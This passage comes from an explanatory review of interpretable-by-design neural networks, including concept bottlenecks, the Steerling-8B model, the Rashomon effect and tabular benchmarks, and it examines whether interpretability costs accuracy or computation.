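A network can also pass extra information through a strict bottleneck in the concept scores. Suppose it gives "red breast" a score of 0.90 for one red-breasted species and 0.99 for another. Both are close to the correct label of 1, so the concept loss is small, but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is called leakage, and it means the name "red breast" describes only part of the information in the score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. Someone could still calculate correctly how changing the score would affect the output, but the name would be misleading.

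One way to detect leakage is to replace the predicted scores with the true labels. Accuracy should rise, because the labels contain no mistakes. If it falls instead, say from 90% to 80%, the predicted scores probably contained information that the labels don't, although the second step may also work poorly on scores of exactly 0 and 1. A more direct test is to take images with identical concept labels and check whether a decoder can recover another property, such as the species, from their concept scores.

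Training the second step only on true labels prevents it from learning to use leaked information, but it then gets no training on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

### How Steerling-8B uses concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, around named concepts. The company offers the model through its own product, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

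Most language models predict one token at a time, but Steerling fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64. Its training constantly replaces tokens with a special mask, so the model learns to treat the mask as missing information. Researchers can therefore use the mask as a sensible baseline for measuring how much each word of a prompt influenced the output.

The concepts come in after the last layer of the transformer. If h is the list of numbers that this layer produces for a token, the model splits it into three parts:

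h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Each of the 33,732 named concepts has its own learned direction, and the model adds these directions together in proportion to the concepts' scores. It does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which it has to learn without labels. A third part, the remainder, is whatever the first two miss. Because the output scores are weighted sums of the entries of h, each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

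However, exactness doesn't show that the names are right. The remainder makes up any difference, so the three parts would add up to h even if the named directions were meaningless. The output layer also receives the same h as it would without the split. Any effect on what the network learns must therefore come from the training procedure, which adds three terms to the usual prediction loss:

- The concept loss compares the scores with labels for chunks of text, typically of 150 tokens or more. If a concept has scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three tokens, the model's probability that the chunk contains it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.84.
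- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to fill the gap between h and the sum of the correct named concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

During the main training run, the last two terms adjust only the unnamed concepts, so the transformer learns from the prediction loss and the concept loss. Training also switches off some of the remainder at random to discourage the model from relying on it. Early on, the model uses the correct named concepts instead of its own predictions, then gradually switches to its predictions. This limits leakage at first, but by the end of training the prediction loss can again push extra information into the scores.

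Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder in smaller test models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, then levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the remainder.

### Where the names come from

A language model, rather than people, wrote the 33,732 concept names. Guide Labs had the model tag 44 million chunks of text, which produced about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to label 1.5 trillion tokens with these concepts.

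In a check of the names, people saw lists of words that are unusually common in text with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept in the words in 55% of their judgements, and little or none in 17%. Other people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72. This is fair evidence that people understand the names, but it doesn't test whether Steerling's scores follow the concepts.

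The labels themselves are less reliable. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 out of 5, on a scale where 2 means that a concept is at least minimally present in the text. Labels from models can also be inconsistent. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could rank pictures of a digit by how red they were. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes gave contradictory answers when the pictures swapped places.

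### What the interpretability scores measure

Guide Labs uses four scores, and the table shows them after each stage of training.

| Score | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the output from concepts (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
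| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The very low concept loss doesn't show that Steerling detects the concepts well, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' test of its labelling model, chunks had about eight labels each. A model that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

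The share of the output from concepts includes the unnamed ones. If N, U and R are the contributions of the named concepts, unnamed concepts and remainder to a token's score, the share is

(|N| + |U|) / (|N| + |U| + |R|).

With N = 1, U = 6 and R = 1, the share is 0.875, close to Steerling's, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. The share can also be high when the concepts cancel out. With N = 5, U = −5 and R = 1, it is 0.91, although N and U sum to zero and the remainder alone determines the score.

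For one of the four measures, a language model judges how well a concept's name matches the tokens its direction favours. The main training run does not directly reward this match, so this measure is the best evidence of the four that the directions mean something. But none of the four would reveal leakage, because none tests whether a concept's score carries information beyond its name.

Steering gives a more practical test, because adding a concept's direction to the model's activity should make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, a judge rated the steered text 1.07 out of 2 for the presence of the target concept and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Guide Labs then trained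 the model to respond to added directions, and the steering scores rose to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality.

### Scaling and the comparison with other models

To measure the cost of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models like Steerling, each with and without the concept layer. Loss fell roughly as a power of the computation C used in training:

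| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | C^(−0.060) | C^(−0.070) |
| Diffusion | C^(−0.053) | C^(−0.072) |

They conclude that concepts impose "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". But the offset is in the exponents, so its effect on the loss changes with scale. For the diffusion models with concepts, the loss falls by an extra 4% or so with every tenfold increase in computation. Taken literally, this means models with concepts would eventually do better than models without them.

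Madsen and colleagues more plausibly attribute the steeper curve to the concept layer's fixed number of concepts. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4% in Steerling, so it puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size. The results are therefore good evidence that the overhead of a fixed list shrinks as models grow, but weaker evidence about how much performance large models still lose. The overhead might not shrink if the list grew too, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts.

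All four interpretability scores improved with scale. The small models with concepts covered a 31-fold range of computation, and Steerling used about 250 times the top of that range. Its loss was 2.72, higher than the predicted 2.61. Three of its interpretability scores were close to the predictions, and the fourth, the overlap between named and unnamed parts, was better than predicted.

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

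| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling is about 11% below the average of the other six models, which supports the claim that it is competitive for its training budget. After tuning, it is about 18 to 22 points behind LLaMA3, LLaDA and OLMo 2. We can't tell how much of either gap comes from the concepts, since the models also differ in their data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues found that some of Steerling's weakness came from hiding too many tokens late in the main run and including too little mathematics and code.

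Barbiero and colleagues provide one outside test of Steerling, although Guide Labs thanks the paper's lead author for feedback on its own manuscript. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to each named concept and found that about 500 concepts, or 1.5%, accounted for nearly all of the sensitivity. Keeping only 16 concepts made it easier to inspect what the predictions depended on, but made the predictions worse. The test left out the unnamed concepts, so it shows how influence is spread among the named ones but not how much of the output they explain.

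### Whether the trade-off is an artefact of design

Barbiero and colleagues also make a general argument that interpretability need not cost accuracy. They start from three premises about a model that a person with limited time can understand:

- The model and the person agree on what each concept means. If the person thinks one apple is rounder than another, the model should give it a higher score for roundness.
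- The output depends only on the concepts, so a change that leaves every concept the same must leave the answer the same.
- The model combines concepts in a way the person can follow, such as a weighted sum.

They acknowledge that such a model may lose information, because concepts calculated from an input can't contain more information than the input does. Their solution is to add a side channel r:

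output = F(concepts) + r(input),

where F is the part that a person can read. Training F on its own loss, with no influence from r, gives exactly the F that the developers would get without a side channel. The side channel then learns to correct F's mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues also encourage the complete model to respond to changes in a concept just as F does. In the bird example, changing "red breast" from 0.2 to 1 raises the robin's score by 3.2, and it should do so whatever the side channel adds.

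The experiments used small language models trained on children's stories with 623 concepts. A model with a strict bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding side channels closed most of the gap, and the paper's new design performed best among the models with concepts. The abstract describes the interpretable models as matching the ordinary ones in performance, but the detailed results show that some gap remains.

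The new design also kept more of the concepts' influence. With an unrestricted side channel, changing a concept had about a third as much effect as in the strict bottleneck, and the new design roughly doubled that effect. A small model built like Steerling showed the weakest effect, but the researchers had to change its concepts by a different method, so the comparison is less direct.

The argument shows that an accurate model can have a readable part, but not that the whole model is readable. When the researchers switched off the side channel, perplexity rose to about the level of the strict bottleneck, so most of the improvement came from the side channel. The complete model also doesn't satisfy the second premise as stated, because the side channel can change the answer while every concept stays the same. Calling the trade-off an artefact of design is therefore too strong for these models,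 which keep their accuracy by reducing the share of the prediction that a person can read.

### Giving a concept a fixed direction

Developers can also fix the position of a few important concepts and let the network arrange the rest. The forum post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an experiment with a tiny network that compresses colours into four numbers and rebuilds them. For examples labelled "red", the loss included an anchoring term,

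λ × distance between the network's encoding and a chosen point.

Other terms kept encodings at length 1, pushed different colours apart, and pulled vivid colours towards the first two of the four dimensions. The labels were deliberately unreliable, so even pure red was labelled "red" only about half the time.

Red still ended up in the chosen place, and the other vivid colours formed a colour wheel around the circle, although none of them had been given a fixed point. The researchers knew where to find red without searching for it. In a layer without an activation function, fixing a position does not have to reduce accuracy, because anchoring can fix one of many equally good rotations.

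According to the post, colours have a simple geometry that concepts such as deception probably lack, and the effect on performance in larger models is unknown. An anchor controls only where the network represents a labelled concept. The network might also store the same information elsewhere, so a developer who removed the anchored direction would have to check whether the network could still use the concept.

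### Penalising explanations

A developer who knows what a network should ignore can build that into the loss. Take the earlier example of a network that sees only red circles and blue squares and has to report colour. Let a be its weight on colour and b its weight on shape, each coded as 1 or −1. Any weights with a + b = 1 give the right answer on the training data. Here b is also an explanation, because it measures how much the output changes when the shape changes. With a penalty on it, the loss is

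(a + b − 1)² + λb²,

whose only minimum is a = 1 and b = 0. The network now relies on colour alone. The penalty has changed what the network learns, at no cost to its training accuracy.

Barbiero and colleagues derive a more general penalty from their second premise. It compares the direction of input change that alters the output fastest with the directions that alter each concept fastest. If these are (3, 4) for the output and (1, 0) for the only concept, the squared cosine of the angle between them is 9/25, or 0.36, so the penalty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The penalty would be zero if the output changed only along the concept's direction. In 2023, Anders and colleagues used a related penalty, on gradients with respect to a network's internal activity, to remove biases from trained models.

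Such penalties limit the network's response to small changes around the examples used to calculate them. The network may still respond to larger changes or behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In controlled tests, Barbiero and colleagues found that their penalties enforced the desired requirements only approximately and only on data like the training data, whereas building those requirements into the architecture made them hold everywhere.

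### Changing the network or labelling part of it

The strict bottleneck and the penalty on shape clearly change what a network can use. For Steerling, the evidence is mixed. In one test on smaller models, the match between concepts' names and their favoured tokens reached about 3.7 out of 5 when Madsen and colleagues kept substituting the correct concepts half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased this out completely. Both versions performed equally well on the language tasks. Training with the correct concepts therefore changed what the named directions meant, but the prediction loss did not favour the version whose names matched better.

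The steering results indicate that, before the extra steering training, the transformer's layers had not learned to treat many of the named directions as signals for their concepts. Steerling's names describe only its last hidden state, and the 32 layers that calculate that state remain as hard to follow as those of an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

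A more direct test would attach the same concept layer to an ordinary model after training, with the transformer's weights fixed. If that model scored as well as Steerling on concept detection, steering and leakage, training with concepts would have added little beyond the labels. If it scored much worse, the concept loss must have changed the representation.

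## Whether interpretability costs performance

Steerling-8B did worse than several models of similar size, but those models differ from it in so many ways that nobody can tell how much its named concepts cost. The claim that interpretability costs performance is also ambiguous, because it can mean at least three things:

- Requiring interpretability can't lower the best training loss that a set of models can reach.
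- Interpretable models predict new data less accurately in practice.
- Reaching a given level of performance takes more computation with an interpretable model.

The statement about training loss is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish the other two.

### A guaranteed cost that can be zero

Let F be all the models a developer could train, and G the interpretable ones among them. Every model in G is also in F, so

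lowest training loss in G ≥ lowest training loss in F.

The same holds for any restriction, including a rule that the first weight must be positive. The two sides can also be equal, as in the earlier example of colour and size, where the network with separate units had the same loss as the rotated one.

Barbiero and colleagues express the same idea in terms of information. If Z is the input, C the concepts calculated from it, Y the correct answer and Ŷ the prediction, then

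I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information can disappear because the concepts omit something or because a readable formula can't use everything in the concepts. Suppose a concept c is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the answer is c². The best straight-line prediction is 1/3 for every input, so it uses none of the information in c. But if the concepts are sufficient and the formula is flexible enough, nothing is lost.

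A model with a higher training loss can also make better predictions on new data. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at random. A model that memorises the training labels has no training error, but on an identical new case its answer disagrees with the new label whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A simple rule that always gives the true answer has a 20% error rate on both the training labels and the new ones.

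Adding a requirement to training can make it faster. In *Are UFOs Real?*, for example, a compression penalty helped a small transformer learn in fewer steps.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that accuracy requires opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin called it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. Rudin argues that deep networks often do no better on such data than much simpler models.

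COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS found a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and previous offences, and the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Using fewer inputs also makes mistakes less likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't test interpretable models against complex trained ones.

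Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid is a better test. On a fixed data set, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data and build better features, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In this case interpretability raised performance in a way that comparisons on fixed data sets don't measure.

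### Why many good models can include a simple one

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within some small amount ε of the best:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε}.

The Rashomon set is similar to the set of equally good networks in the definition of pull. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

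*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) explains why a large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one. The paper first considers an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all models. If there are 100,000 models and 1% are good, the chance that 526 simple ones include no good model is only about 0.5%. If 0.1% are good, it takes about 5,000 simple models to make that chance equally low.

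Simple models aren't really a random sample, so a second argument relies on how close they are to complex ones. Suppose every model is a point on a line, with a simple model at each whole number. If all the models from 3.2 to 4.4 are good, that stretch is longer than 1, so it must contain a simple model, in this case 4. A stretch shorter than 1 may contain none, such as the one from 3.2 to 3.8. A larger Rashomon set therefore gives a stronger guarantee, provided every complex model has a simple one nearby.

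Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider this condition reasonable for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. The condition is harder to justify for networks that process pixels or words. A "simple" model in the theorem is only one that comes from a smaller set, so a person may not be able to read it.

Standard algorithms can fail to find a good simple model even when one exists. CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even when researchers rerun it on many samples of the data. Newer algorithms search directly for small, accurate trees. Gradient descent could likewise miss readable networks that perform well.

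### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. Whether someone will commit a crime within two years depends partly on chance events that no model can predict. Their argument has four steps:

1. Random labels make a model's measured error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time. If 20% of labels flip at random, its measured error rises to 26%, and the variance of the error on each example rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.
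2. Higher variance allows a larger gap between training and test performance. The main term in their bound on this gap is proportional to σ/√n, where σ² is the variance and n is the number of examples. Here it rises by about 46%.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test models on held-out data, and switch to simpler ones. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.
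4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, so an even simpler one may work too. They found this pattern in 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

The √n in the second step matters for large networks. With a hundred times as many examples, the main term is a tenth as large, so noise is a much weaker reason to choose a simpler model.

A Rashomon set can also be large because the classes are far apart. Rudin and colleagues point out that this is why almost any method works well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little label noise. They also describe cases where a trade-off is likely, such as when the labels come from a complicated function with no noise. Approximating an existing model is one of these cases, because the target is the model's exact output. An accuracy loss from replacing part of a trained network with a readable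 approximation is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a readable network would lose if developers trained it on the original data.

### Recent comparisons on tabular data

In tabular data, each row is a person or an item and each column is a named property. An interpretable model here is one that a person can read as a whole. The most successful kind is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each property:

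prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that Breiman believed in a trade-off partly because the simple models of the time were too simple. In a linear model, the score changes by the same amount for every extra year of age. In an additive model, the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, and a person can still read the curve. Explainable boosting machines are additive models that can also include terms for pairs of properties.

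Rudin and colleagues compared models on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. A two-layer additive model predicted defaults with 73.8% accuracy, against 72.3% for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the results suggest that the three models perform equally well. A single tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%.

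*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an even smaller difference. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and its best competitor, a large pretrained model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable model made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

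*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives in 68,500 runs on 20 data sets. It concluded that there was no strict trade-off on tabular data.

Interpretable models sometimes perform worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets using macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best interpretable model beat XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, by 0.002 on one data set. It trailed by 0.004 to 0.020 on five others and by 0.064 on the seventh, where XGBoost scored 0.942. The paper's own model, XNNTab, is a neural network that bases its predictions on features from a sparse autoencoder. It did at least as well as an ordinary neural network on six of the seven data sets, so its disadvantage against XGBoost may have little to do with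 interpretability.

The evidence that interpretable models take longer to train is stronger. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. One method that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the standard method and produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees. Training can still be quick, since the same family of algorithms found Rudin and colleagues' seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, not with opaque ones.

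### Why tables may be a poor guide to images and language

Additive models work when each column matters mostly on its own. They fail, for example, when the answer is 1 if exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. In any additive model, the predictions for "both off" and "both on" have the same total as the predictions for the two mixed cases. The correct totals are 0 and 2, so no additive model can get all four cases right. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose performance when interactions among many properties dominate.

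Adding a term for every pair solves the problem with two switches, but it doesn't scale to images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising a dog depends on much larger groups. A single pixel also has no useful meaning, so most of what an image network does is build meaningful features. A table already has these in columns such as "number of late payments".

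Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a curve for each connection, and these curves are meant to make deep networks more readable. In their survey of models designed to be readable, Gao and colleagues cite a finding that, as these networks grow, they often need more computation than standard networks, are harder to train and perform worse.

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the label isn't random. This explanation fits image classification better than next-token prediction, because several words can often continue the same sentence. Another reason for language models to be complex is that they train on trillions of tokens, which makes noisy labels less likely to cause the overfitting that would lead an analyst to choose a simpler model.

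Rudin and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out readable networks for such data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes vision networks that compare an image with stored examples, or separate concepts inside the network, and are as accurate as unrestricted ones. These networks are readable only in some respects, not as a whole. An approach that works well on tables can greatly reduce performance on language, where Barbiero and colleagues' strict bottleneck did far worse than an ordinary model.

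*Interpretable Machine Learning* also gives a rule of thumb. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on a problem, its Rashomon set is probably large, and it's worth searching for a simple model. Developers can make this comparison with little effort before they commit to an opaque model.

### Converting loss into computation

The cost of an interpretable language model can look small or large depending on the unit. Suppose the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove, falls with training computation C as

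reducible loss = k × C^(−0.05),

where k is a constant and the exponent is an assumed figure. If an interpretable design raises this loss by 2%, the developer can return to the original level by multiplying computation by

1.02^(1/0.05) = 1.02^20 = 1.49.

A 2% rise in loss is therefore equivalent to about 49% more computation. The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Rise in reducible loss | Computation needed, exponent 0.05 | Computation needed, exponent 0.10 |
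|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 times | 1.10 times |
| 2% | 1.49 times | 1.22 times |
| 5% | 2.65 times | 1.63 times |
| 10% | 6.73 times | 2.59 times |

The percentage by which loss rises also depends on whether it is measured against the total loss or only the reducible part. If the total loss is 2.0 and 1.5 of that is uncertainty no model could remove, a 2% rise in the total is 0.04, or 8% of the reducible 0.5. If reducible loss falls in proportion to computation to the power −0.05, offsetting that rise takes 4.7 times as much computation.

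The conversion assumes that both designs improve at the same rate, but Guide Labs' test models with and without concepts had different exponents. The equivalent amount of computation would therefore change with scale.

### Whether more capable models are harder to read

Comparisons across existing models address the separate question of whether readability changes as performance improves. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, describes Olah's conjecture that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat more capable ones are harder because they can form only confused versions of useful concepts. Readability would then rise as better models form crisp concepts that people recognise, and might fall again as models surpass people and use unfamiliar concepts.

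Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that units in vision models were no easier to interpret when the model or its data set was larger. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. People saw examples that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some of the newest were harder to interpret.

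The models differed in architecture and training as well as scale, so the study can't show that accuracy caused the decline. Cammarata later made GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, much more readable by updating its design without changing its size. The number of neurons also matters, since inneratom-ai found that larger language models need more neurons per token.

Other researchers measure whether networks recognise images as people do. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found that across 84 networks, the more accurate ones tended to use less human-like strategies. But when they trained networks to match human strategies, the networks became both more human-like and more accurate, so the conflict was avoidable. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of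 biology*, report that networks' similarity to primate vision rose with accuracy at first, then levelled off and in some cases fell as the networks approached or passed human accuracy.

This resembles the later part of Olah's curve. But similarity to people is only indirect evidence of interpretability, because researchers can also describe unfamiliar features, such as the waves in modular addition.

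### Costs reported for each training method

The costs of the methods in earlier sections are hard to rank because each comparison holds something different equal.

| Method | Reported cost | What the comparison held equal |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU without normalisation | Performs like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller | Model size |
| Higher class selectivity (α = 5) | Accuracy falls from 51.57% to about 25% | Architecture and data |
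| TopK on hidden states | Loss rises by 0.22 to 0.24 | Width, depth and amount of text |
| TopK on MLP neurons | Eight times as many neurons per layer | Loss |
| Single-neuron experts | Perplexity improves, but the model stores more parameters | Training computation |
| Weight sparsity | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation | Approximate capability |
| Strict concept bottleneck | More than ten times the perplexity | Basic architecture and training text |
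| Steerling-8B | Average score about 11% lower before instruction tuning | Approximate size only; the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation |

The conversion between loss and computation makes some of these figures easier to compare. With an exponent of 0.05, a model that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same loss has a reducible loss 26% to 41% higher at equal computation. The TopK limit on hidden states raised the narrower model's loss by about 10%, which corresponds to more than six times as much computation, and the multiple is higher if part of the loss is irreducible. The conversion can't put the benefits on a common scale, because the researchers measured readability in different ways, from the number of connections in a circuit to whether a language model could predict a neuron's activity.
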